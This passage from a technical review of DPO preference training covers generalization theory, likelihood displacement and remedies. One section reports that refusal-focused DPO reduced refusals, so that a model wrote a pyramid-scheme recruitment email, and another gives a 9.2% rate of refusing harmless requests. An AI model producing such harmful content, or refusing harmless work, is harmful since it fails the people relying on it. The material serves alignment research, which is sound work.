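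If the error weight stayed at 0.5, twenty such updates would multiply the odds of an instruction-first answer by e², or about 7.4, and raise its probability to 65%. If that answer had started at one in a million, the same updates would raise it to only about seven in a million. In this simple model, a comparison shifts the log-odds on other prompts, and the resulting change in an answer's frequency depends on its base frequency on each prompt.

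Incidental differences, such as fewer exclamation marks in the preferred responses, survive the subtraction in the same way.

The same formula has uses outside style. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to over-refusal, where a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. The paper tracks only the first token of the answer, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether a model refuses.

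The prediction is true almost by definition for a single tiny step, but real training takes thousands of steps, and the similarities change as the parameters do. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this in some runs. When fine-tuning keeps the model close to its pretrained parameters, training becomes equivalent to learning with a fixed table of similarities. An experimenter could therefore compute S before training, predict which held-out answers will gain probability, and compare the prediction with a full DPO run. If the predicted order were wrong, the similarities measured at the start would not predict generalization.

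According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), raising the probability of a preferred response has such a local effect that, in a diverse dataset, other examples contribute negligibly to the increase. Lowering the probability of a dispreferred response also has only a weak effect on other examples, but these effects add up to a substantial one across the dataset.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) comes closer to testing the formula's two terms. The researchers recorded the finished DPO model's answers to held-out prompts and measured whether each half of the loss moved the policy towards those answers during training. At first, raising the probability of preferred responses moved the policy towards those answers, and lowering the probability of dispreferred responses moved it away. Later, raising the probability of preferred responses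 moved it away from them. The researchers suggest that lowering the probability of dispreferred responses may account for part of DPO's advantage over SFT on unseen tasks.

### Im and Li's bound for many values

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, get from one training step to a guarantee about new prompts by choosing a setting where the similarities are simple enough to follow the margin through training. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement. For a value such as risk aversion, the preferred response is positive if the statement expresses the value and negative if the statement opposes it.

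Each of the K values has two clusters of prompts in the model's final embedding space. The clusters for value i are centred at b + cᵢ and b − cᵢ, where b is common to all prompts and the cᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to b and to each other. Training uses Q prompts from each cluster, or 2KQ in total. Responses are one token long, and training updates only the last layer, which turns embeddings into token scores.

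The margin of prompt j then grows at the rate

(β²/τ) × average over training prompts i of [σ(−mᵢ) × token overlap × embedding overlap]

where τ is an inverse learning rate. Token overlap is 2 if the two pairs have the same preferred and dispreferred tokens, −2 if these are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no tokens in common. Embedding overlap is the inner product of the two prompts' embeddings.

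Training examples from its own cluster help a prompt about risk aversion, and so do examples from the opposite cluster, where both factors are negative and their product is positive. Examples of values with different answer tokens have no effect. If no two values share tokens, only a fraction 1/K of the data helps any given prompt. Ignoring noise, the prompt's margin then initially grows at a rate of β²/(Kτ), so doubling the number of values halves this rate.

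The path matters because the error weights depend on the margins. Im and Li stop training early, at a time when every training margin is between 0.027 and log 3, or about 1.10. This keeps all the error weights between 0.25 and 0.5, so no group of examples can dominate. A new prompt drawn from the same clusters follows nearly the same equation, and its margin ends up positive unless its embedding is unusually far from the centre. The resulting bound is

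share of new prompts with a margin of zero or less ≤ 2KQ²e^(−Q/45)

With 10 values, the bound falls below 5% at about 880 prompts per cluster, in line with Im and Li's figure of more than 875. It takes about 995 prompts per cluster with 100 values and about 1,108 with 1,000, so the number needed per cluster grows with the logarithm of K, the number of values. The total grows slightly faster than K, from about 17,600 prompts to 199,000 to 2.2 million.

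These figures are not a sound basis for planning data collection, because they use only the theorem's error term. The theorem holds with a stated minimum probability, and for ten values the formula for that probability is negative until Q reaches about 160,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing at Q = 875.

The theorem's conditions are also far from those of a real assistant. The noise limit puts a typical prompt within about 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the two centres for a value are 2 apart. No answer token may appear more than four times across the clusters' responses, which rules out a large set of values that all use "yes" and "no". Im and Li derive an equation for longer responses but no bound. They also assume that test prompts come from the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover prompts from a different one.

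Even within the setting, success means only that the implicit reward ranks the two responses correctly. Im and Li point out that with margins capped at log 3, training cannot make the preferred response more likely than the dispreferred one if the reference model favours the dispreferred one by a factor of more than 3^(1/β), or about 59,000 at β = 0.1.

Im and Li's experiments support part of the theory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings of ten sets of persona statements had a large shared component and were nearly at right angles to one another once it was removed. When they trained the model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 values, margins grew more slowly with more values, both in last-layer training and in full fine-tuning. Test error in three models rose almost linearly with the number of values, with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99.

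That linear rise is consistent with the factor K in the bound, but slower learning over the same number of steps could also produce it. Testing the logarithmic law would require training every model to the same margin and measuring how many prompts per value each needs to reach the same test error. If that number rose in proportion to K, the law would fail outside its toy setting.

Im and Li's approach also predicts the order in which a model learns preferences. In their earlier *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, DPO learns a preference faster when the embeddings separate its two sides better, so a short run should favour the best-separated preferences even if others matter more. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) extends the finite-step analysis to wrong labels and to a wider family of losses.

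### Bounds that don't assume clusters

A more classical approach bounds the error for any distribution of prompts, provided that new comparisons come from the same distribution as the training ones. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for DPO with scores clipped to lie between −B and B. Its bound on the excess loss over the best possible predictor is the sum of errors from the network's limited capacity, the failure of the Bradley–Terry model, and having only n comparisons.

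The guarantee is very loose because it is so general. One part of the sampling error is 2M√(log(2/α)/2n), where M = log(1 + e^(2B)) and α is the permitted chance of failure. With 40,500 comparisons, the size of HelpSteer3, B = 2 and α = 5%, this part is 0.054. Wills and colleagues convert excess loss into lost ranking accuracy by doubling it and taking the square root, so this part alone allows a shortfall of 33 percentage points. The bound correctly implies that more data helps, but developers can't use it to predict how well a particular model will do.

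Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds add, so annotators should prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If the true figure is 90%, no assignment of rewards can fit all three comparisons, even though most annotators agree on the order of each pair. Wills and colleagues call the average squared mismatch over random triples the triangle-curl. They prove that, if preferences and scores stay within fixed limits, the triangle-curl gives a lower bound on the excess loss that holds however large the network is.

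Researchers could test whether this matters by collecting many votes on triples of responses and estimating the curl. Where the curl is high, bigger models should stop getting better at predicting votes long before they reach the maximum accuracy that annotators' disagreement allows.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives another bound, for linear scores, which is tighter when training can require a larger margin for each pair. The paper uses this bound only as intuition for its variant of DPO, in which the required margins change during training and can be zero.

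### Coverage: which responses the data must include

Coverage theory concerns how much of what the policy might write must be in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two coverage conditions, assuming that the reference model generated the responses.

Global coverage requires that any policy that training could produce makes each response at most C times as likely as the reference model does. Under this condition, DPO falls short of the best achievable RLHF objective by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses. C can be very large for long answers. The specific wine answer had a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, so C would have to be about 10²⁶ to cover a policy that always wrote it.

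Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Suppose the reference model produces only two responses, and DPO learns their rewards almost perfectly, with each implicit reward too low by 0.01. At β = 0.1, each response then has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% can go to a third response that isn't in the data. The reference model never produces that response, so the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the loss in the objective. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be finite, but the 9.5% could still go to nonsense.

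RLHF needs only local coverage. This means that for any policy within a set KL divergence of the reference model, the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's stays below a limit. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty also applies when probability shifts to responses outside the preference data. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

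The separation is real but less reassuring than it sounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, but a response can still become e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as before. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can allow exponentially large probability ratios. They also assume the reward model is accurate on average over the reference model's responses, but it could still be inaccurate on rare responses that the policy later makes common.

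The theory suggests a testable fix. HyPO adds a KL divergence penalty to DPO, measured on fresh samples from the policy that need no labels. On summarization, it raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The 1.4-billion-parameter model gained less, going from 42.2% to 46.4%, with standard deviations of about 2.5 points. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so controlling drift doesn't account for the whole advantage of online training.

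### Covering features instead of responses

If preference data had to contain every good response, DPO could never work on long answers. Shared features offer a way out. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, of which the first has only feature 1, the third has only feature 2, and the second has half of each. The reference model writes each a third of the time. Let feature 1 be worth 1 and feature 2 be worth 10. (The paper prints these weights the other way round, which would make the first response the best.)

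The preference pairs contain only the first two responses, with rewards of 1 and 5.5. Their difference implies that feature 2 is worth 9 more than feature 1, so the third response should score 4.5 above the second. At β = 1, the ideal policy raises the unseen third response from 33% to 98.9% and lowers the second from 33% to 1.1%, although annotators preferred the second in nearly every pair. The probability of preferred responses can therefore fall even when a model generalizes very well.

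Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. They trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, even though it was not among the 50, while preferred training responses became less likely. They then gave each of 500 responses its own independent parameter and trained DPO on pairs from half of them. The unseen half became more likely on average, but nothing in the training favoured the good responses among them.

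The gradient-similarity formula explains this. A comparison carries information about unseen responses when they share features with the compared ones. With independent parameters, the gradient similarity between different responses is zero apart from the effect of rescaling probabilities. The same algebra would extend to new prompts if the features described prompts and responses together, but Song and colleagues draw training and test prompts from the same distribution and don't prove that extension. The algebra does predict that removing all pairs that differ in a given feature should hurt generalization far more than removing the same number of pairs at random.

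Some DPO theory does not address this problem. For example, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) assume in *Differential Information* that there is enough preference data to cover every response, so their results on the ideal policy do not cover how it handles gaps in the data.

### Coverage that changes during training

Newer work treats coverage as something training can improve. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO on fresh pairs sampled from the current policy. If each batch is large enough, every update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, which makes its samples more informative for the next update. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A learner limited to samples from the initial policy improves more slowly, however it uses them. In the paper's experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed the off-policy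 version and improved steadily from round to round.

That result assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a policy that is linear in known features. Because common and rare responses share features, samples of common responses also teach the policy about ones too rare to be sampled. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) takes the more cautious view that refreshing the preference data is not enough to overcome limited exploration when the model rarely produces the desired behaviour.

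For offline data, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) measures coverage for particular pairs of policies. It proves that a learner can use its estimates directly, without the computationally demanding step of discounting responses whose estimates are uncertain. If this carried over to language models, discounting should help little where the data already cover the relevant responses.

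Researchers could test the on-policy theory directly by running several rounds of on-policy DPO with progressively smaller batches, starting from models that differ in how often they show the desired behaviour before training. The theory guarantees fast convergence only when the batch size is above a threshold that depends on coverage, so models that rarely show the behaviour should need larger batches. If these models improved just as quickly with small batches, coverage as defined here would not be what limits them.

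## Experiments on where probability goes when the margin grows

DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses, even those it trains on. The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin, but that doesn't explain why the probability falls, and a short calculation suggests that it shouldn't.

Take again the toy policy with a separate logit for each response. One DPO step raises the preferred response's logit by some amount s and lowers the dispreferred response's by s. If the two responses had probabilities p and q before the step, the preferred response's log-probability changes by

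Δ = s − log(p·eˢ + q·e⁻ˢ + 1 − p − q)

The expression inside the logarithm is a weighted average of eˢ, e⁻ˢ and 1, so it cannot exceed eˢ, and Δ cannot be negative.

The falls that researchers observe in the preferred response's probability must therefore come from parameters that responses share. By the gradient-similarity formula, a small step lowers this probability when the preferred response's gradient similarity to the dispreferred response exceeds its similarity to itself. This can happen if the two gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is longer.

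Log-probabilities also fall on pairs outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO on a test set and found that the typical log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses had dropped sharply.

### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or between tokens, and the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues reproduced it by training on a single prompt with one-token responses, which leaves little room for interference.

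Each prompt contained the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" and a statement about whether ends justify means. The researchers first trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with SFT for one epoch on 1,000 such prompts. They then trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with β = 0.1. They ran each setting ten times with different prompts and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, which left at least five runs per setting.

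| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
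| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space, but the models treat them as separate tokens. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. For example, displacement is catastrophic if a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" becomes more likely to say "Yes".

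Each arrow in the table marks the largest fall between any two training steps, not the change from start to finish. The paper's appendix also lists gains since the start of DPO. OLMo's "Yes" was 0.87 above its starting probability by step 5 and still 0.18 above it at step 100. In four of the six rows, the preferred token was more likely at the end of DPO than at the start. The exceptions are OLMo's "No" and Llama's "Yes", where other spellings took almost all the probability.

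The rise of the opposite answer was also brief. In all eight OLMo runs that trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers by step 5, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25, variants of "no" had replaced it. The effect still matters because developers usually train on each pair only a few times and might stop during such a phase.

Skipping SFT didn't prevent the drops in probability. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10, although opposite answers became noticeably more likely only in Gemma. IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, mostly produced smaller drops, but OLMo's probability of answering "No" again fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

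### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token also has a list of numbers, its unembedding, and the inner product of the two lists is the token's logit. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, the preferred token could never become less likely. This is the one-token version of the calculation above.

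But training also moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This shifts every token's logit by an amount that depends on how closely its unembedding aligns with that difference.

In an invented example, unembeddings are single numbers on a scale from disagreement to agreement. The preferred "No" is at −1 and "Never" is at −1.5, so subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +0.5, a move towards agreement.

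| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | −0.5 | 60% | 40.2% |
| Never (dispreferred) | −1.5 | −0.75 | 10% | 5.2% |
| Yes | +1 | +0.5 | 30% | 54.6% |

The DPO loss has improved because "No" has gone from 6 to 7.7 times as likely as "Never", but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

In a real model, training also adjusts the unembeddings, which helps the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The measured geometry does allow side effects. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it, so moving in the direction of this difference has little to do with "No" itself.

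This theory describes how probabilities change at one instant of training, and it assumes that training can set hidden embeddings freely. It explains how opposite answers can gain probability, but it doesn't predict how long the gain will last.

### Finding the pairs that cause the fall

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

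CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. The score therefore compares the preferred response's similarity to the dispreferred response with its similarity to itself, as in the gradient condition above. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The exact formula gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, whereas CHES sets every coefficient to one. This is a rough simplification, since only slightly more than two-thirds of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets examined.

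The score still predicted which pairs would lower the probability of their preferred responses. The researchers scored pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and selected five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset. Higher-scoring subsets always produced larger drops in the log-probability of their preferred responses, while the lowest-scoring subsets produced increases. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not identify the pairs that caused the drops.

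CHES partly measures length. Over 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden embeddings on this dataset were positive, so longer responses have larger embedding sums. If every inner product were 1, a pair with a 100-token preferred response and a 200-token dispreferred one would score 100 × 200 − 100² = +10,000, and swapping the labels would give −20,000, whatever the texts contained. Razin and colleagues therefore divide by length when they use the score to filter data.

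### Refusal training that reduced refusals

They then tested a case where displacement could do harm. They took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, used 85% (about 370) for training and held out the rest. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

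After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts, so the loss of refusals extended to new requests of the same kind. In one case, Llama originally gave two refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after being trained to prefer one refusal over the other.

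Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. From such a pair, a model can learn only that one refusal is better than another, and lowering the probability of the worse one also lowers the probability of refusals in general. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

Aggressive training may partly explain the size of the drop. The researchers chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which was fifty times the rate in their other DPO experiments. They don't claim that such failures are universal and note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following.

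### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explain falling probabilities through the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. When training pushes down one token's log-probability, the gradient lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Tokens that are already likely gain the most, and the probabilities of the rest can fall even though training didn't push them down directly.

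The following worked example applies one large step to four tokens.

| Token | Before | After pushing down Z | After pushing down W |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| X | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| Y | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Z | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Z had only one percentage point of probability to lose, but pushing it down raised W by ten points, most of which came from X and Y. If the preferred response contains X at this position, that response has become less likely. Pushing down the common token W instead raises all the others.

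With one-token responses, the upward and downward pushes act on the same distribution, so these side effects cancel. Longer responses soon diverge from each other, and the downward push then acts at positions where no upward push balances it, except for what carries over through shared parameters. Squeezing therefore can't be the main reason for the falls in the one-word experiments, but it may well contribute to falls in ordinary training.

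Ren and Sutherland tracked a range of responses similar to the preferred and dispreferred ones and found that none became more likely during off-policy DPO. Their probabilities fell further after longer SFT, as the theory predicts, because longer SFT concentrates probability on fewer tokens. The theory also suggests why some DPO-trained models repeat phrases, since probability keeps moving to whatever was already most likely.

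The example also shows why on-policy data should help. Dispreferred responses generated by the model itself tend to consist of tokens to which it assigns high probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tests a way to get some of this benefit with off-policy pairs. It adds the dispreferred responses to the fine-tuning data, which makes them less improbable when DPO starts, and the probabilities of other responses then fall more slowly.

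*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, because lowering a response's probability makes errors grow fastest there. It proposes an optimizer that avoids sharply curved regions.

### Probability that spreads to unseen responses

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes three features of DPO: the probability of dispreferred responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability disperses to responses that appear in no preference pair.

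The paper's mathematical argument is weaker than it looks. It shows that the loss's derivative with respect to the dispreferred response's probability, q, is p/q times as large as the one for the preferred response's probability, p, so it grows enormously as q approaches zero. But this is largely because the derivatives are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, they are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. In the paper's own appendix, the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale.

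The toy experiment is more informative. A small neural network with shared weights chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were each the best answer to one prompt, four were dispreferred, and two were unseen, meaning they appeared in no preference pair. The other eight started at 12% probability each, which left 4% in total for the two unseen responses. During DPO, the preferred responses gained probability at first but later fell along with the dispreferred ones, and probability moved to the unseen responses.

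In this starting setup, meant to imitate on-policy data, the probability of the best response peaked at about 60% and little probability leaked away. Yan and colleagues also tried starting the preferred responses, the dispreferred ones or both at a probability of only 2%, to imitate off-policy data, and the problems were worse. The toy network trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, while DPO on language models typically runs for about one, so the experiment exaggerates the effect by design.

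They repeated the four-way comparison on mathematics with the Baichuan2 language models, using 5,826 training prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave full marks to answers to test problems.

| Preferred responses | Dispreferred responses | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9% | 44.2% |
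| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Using Baichuan's own answers for both the preferred and dispreferred responses worked best in both models, and the dispreferred responses also lost probability most slowly in that setup. The other rows fit the theory less well. Fully off-policy pairs were the worst for the smaller model but the second best for the larger one. The scores don't show where the lost probability went, so they are only indirect evidence of dispersion in real language models.

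### A large margin with no change in behaviour

The opposite failure also occurs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests.

In the second attempt, on the first generation of the model, each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer that the model had written. After 153 steps at β = 0.1, ranking accuracy on the training pairs, measured by implicit reward, was close to 100% and the margin was 1.03. But the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its behaviour didn't change on four of the training prompts either.

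The preferred refusals became more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. Their implicit reward was +0.85, which at β = 0.1 means that a typical refusal had become e^8.5, or about 4,900, times as likely as under the reference model. The harmful answers had become about a sixth as likely. If a refusal started at one in ten million, this increase would raise its probability only to about one in 2,000.

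Menezes and colleagues point out that the first token of an answer largely decides whether the model refuses, whereas the margin covers two complete texts. If a 30-token refusal gained its 8.5 units of log-probability evenly across its tokens, each token would be only a third more likely, and a first token that started at 1% would reach 1.3%. The model would still hardly ever start a refusal, although it would be much better at continuing one that someone else had started.

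The samples are tiny, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement. A model that refused 17% of such requests would still refuse none of 16 about one time in twenty. The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs from other sources on the second-generation model and also failed, but the report gives no refusal rate for it.

SFT on refusals did work. The second-generation model had refused 1–3% of harmful requests. After training to imitate 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, it refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, but also 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The comparison isn't controlled, because the data and the model generation both differed from the second DPO attempt. But the result fits the explanation that imitation training keeps raising the probability of a refusal's first token until the token is likely, while DPO's gradient shrinks once the margin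 is large.

### Is a fall always a problem?

A fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless, or even desirable, if equally good or better answers become more likely. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" lost its probability to "yes" with a leading space, a change no user would have noticed. Long answers have many near-equivalents, so the probability of one exact text is a poor measure of the quality of what the model writes. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the preferred training responses lost probability while a better unseen one gained.

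In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for raising the absolute probability of the preferred response. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The third replaced the model's own answers with "gold" pairs, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal written by various models and labelled by humans.

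| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the SFT term |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Training on filtered pairs made the preferred refusals far less likely, but the models refused more often, so other refusals must have become more likely. Judging the runs by the log-probability of preferred responses would have meant rejecting the filtered run, even though it increased refusals more than adding the SFT term did. A drop in that log-probability is therefore a reason to sample answers from the model and see which responses have become more likely.

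### What the remedies fix, and what they cost

Adding an SFT term is the most direct remedy, and the table shows that it raises the probability of preferred responses. However, it adds a coefficient to tune, and the tuned value was ten times higher for Gemma than for Llama in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The term also pulls the model towards one particular response, even when others would be just as good.

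Filtering removes the pairs that cause the harm and needs only one pass of the model over the dataset to compute the scores. But in the refusal experiment, keeping 5% of the data meant training on fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, and keeping more brought back the drop in refusals. Discarding that much data loses little when most pairs compare two near-identical refusals. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering would help in general instruction-following, where small differences between two good answers may be what developers want to teach.

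Yan and colleagues instead weaken the downward push on dispreferred responses by giving them their own, smaller β. Lowering this β from 0.1 to about 0.08 helped the model write Chinese poems to strict formal rules, but lowering it further hurt. In mathematics, 0.01 still beat ordinary DPO. The researchers suspect that too weak a push makes DPO behave more like SFT and generalize somewhat less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* gives some support for this, because in its experiments the downward push helped shape the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts but had no clear effect on answers to prompts like those in training.

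*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) limits how far the pair's combined probability can move. The paper first shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective that penalizes drift only on responses in the dataset. The best policy for that objective cuts a training response to at most 37% of its original probability whenever some response outside the data has an equal or higher reward. Such a response will usually exist, because the data contains only two responses per prompt. The DPO loss is therefore compatible with an objective that favours these falls, but this doesn't show that training follows that objective.

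If the preferred response starts at 1% and the rejected one at 4%, and the constraint holds their total at 5% while training triples the ratio of preferred to rejected, the preferred response rises to 2.1%. In tests on two datasets and three models of up to 13 billion parameters, Asadi and colleagues found that C2-DPO beat ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks scored by a language model, with no extra computation. However, a strict limit also blocks useful falls in probability, such as the one in Song and colleagues' simulation. Like Guo and colleagues' PRO, C2-DPO also does not determine which other answers gain probability.

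In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine three protections. An anchoring term works like the SFT term, a second term penalizes the model if tokens in the dispreferred response become too improbable, and the loss stops pushing the margin up once it is large enough. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

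| Model | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SLIME | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME won every comparison on MT-Bench, but the Arena-Hard results are mixed, with gaps about as large as the margins of error. Removing the anchoring term cut Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, more than removing any other part, so protecting the preferred response seems to account for most of the gain. The method has seven settings to tune, and each result comes from a single random seed. Afanasyev and Iov attribute the improvement to preserving the likelihood of preferred responses, but they report only benchmark scores. Measuring those likelihoods before and after training, with and without the anchor, would test the explanation directly.

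## Tests of ranking on unseen comparisons

Most of the experiments so far tracked probabilities on training pairs or on similar prompts. To test generalization more broadly, researchers train a model on one set of preference pairs and measure its ranking accuracy on another.

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurately a reward model can predict their labels. If 75% of annotators would prefer response A in every test pair and one annotator labels each pair, no reward model can match more than 75% of the labels. Two annotators would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so a reward model can beat the agreement between two people by predicting the majority view. If three annotators vote on each label, the limit rises to 84.4%.

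How often people agree with preference labels varies widely by task. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had an undergraduate check samples from seven datasets. The student agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time on a dataset where the labels show which of two comments on a Reddit debating forum won more upvotes. A score of 65% would therefore be poor for a reward model on most of these datasets but very good on the Reddit one.

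### Explicit and implicit rewards on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of how explicit and implicit rewards rank new pairs in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained both kinds on one dataset at a time: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, Arena conversations, or UltraFeedback. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, including summaries and answers to questions that need web research. They used three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and repeated each run three times.

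Averaging their results over the nine combinations of language model and training set gives these ranking accuracies by reward:

| Reward | Held-out pairs, same dataset | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

On the same dataset, the explicit reward did better in 52% of the comparisons, which is close to even. On the other datasets, it did better in over 90%. Lin and colleagues reported an average gap of 3 points and a maximum of 7.

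Changing datasets lowered the scores of both kinds of reward by much more than that, about 10 points for explicit rewards and 13 for implicit ones. Part of this drop may come from differences in who labelled the data. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and one of the other datasets, while people labelled the remaining four. A reward model could learn GPT-4's preferences perfectly and still lose points when the test labels come from people.

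Switching datasets changes both the prompts and the responses, so the researchers also tested each change separately with the 2-billion-parameter model. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had versions of Llama 3 write new answers. The explicit reward ranked pairs better in both tests.

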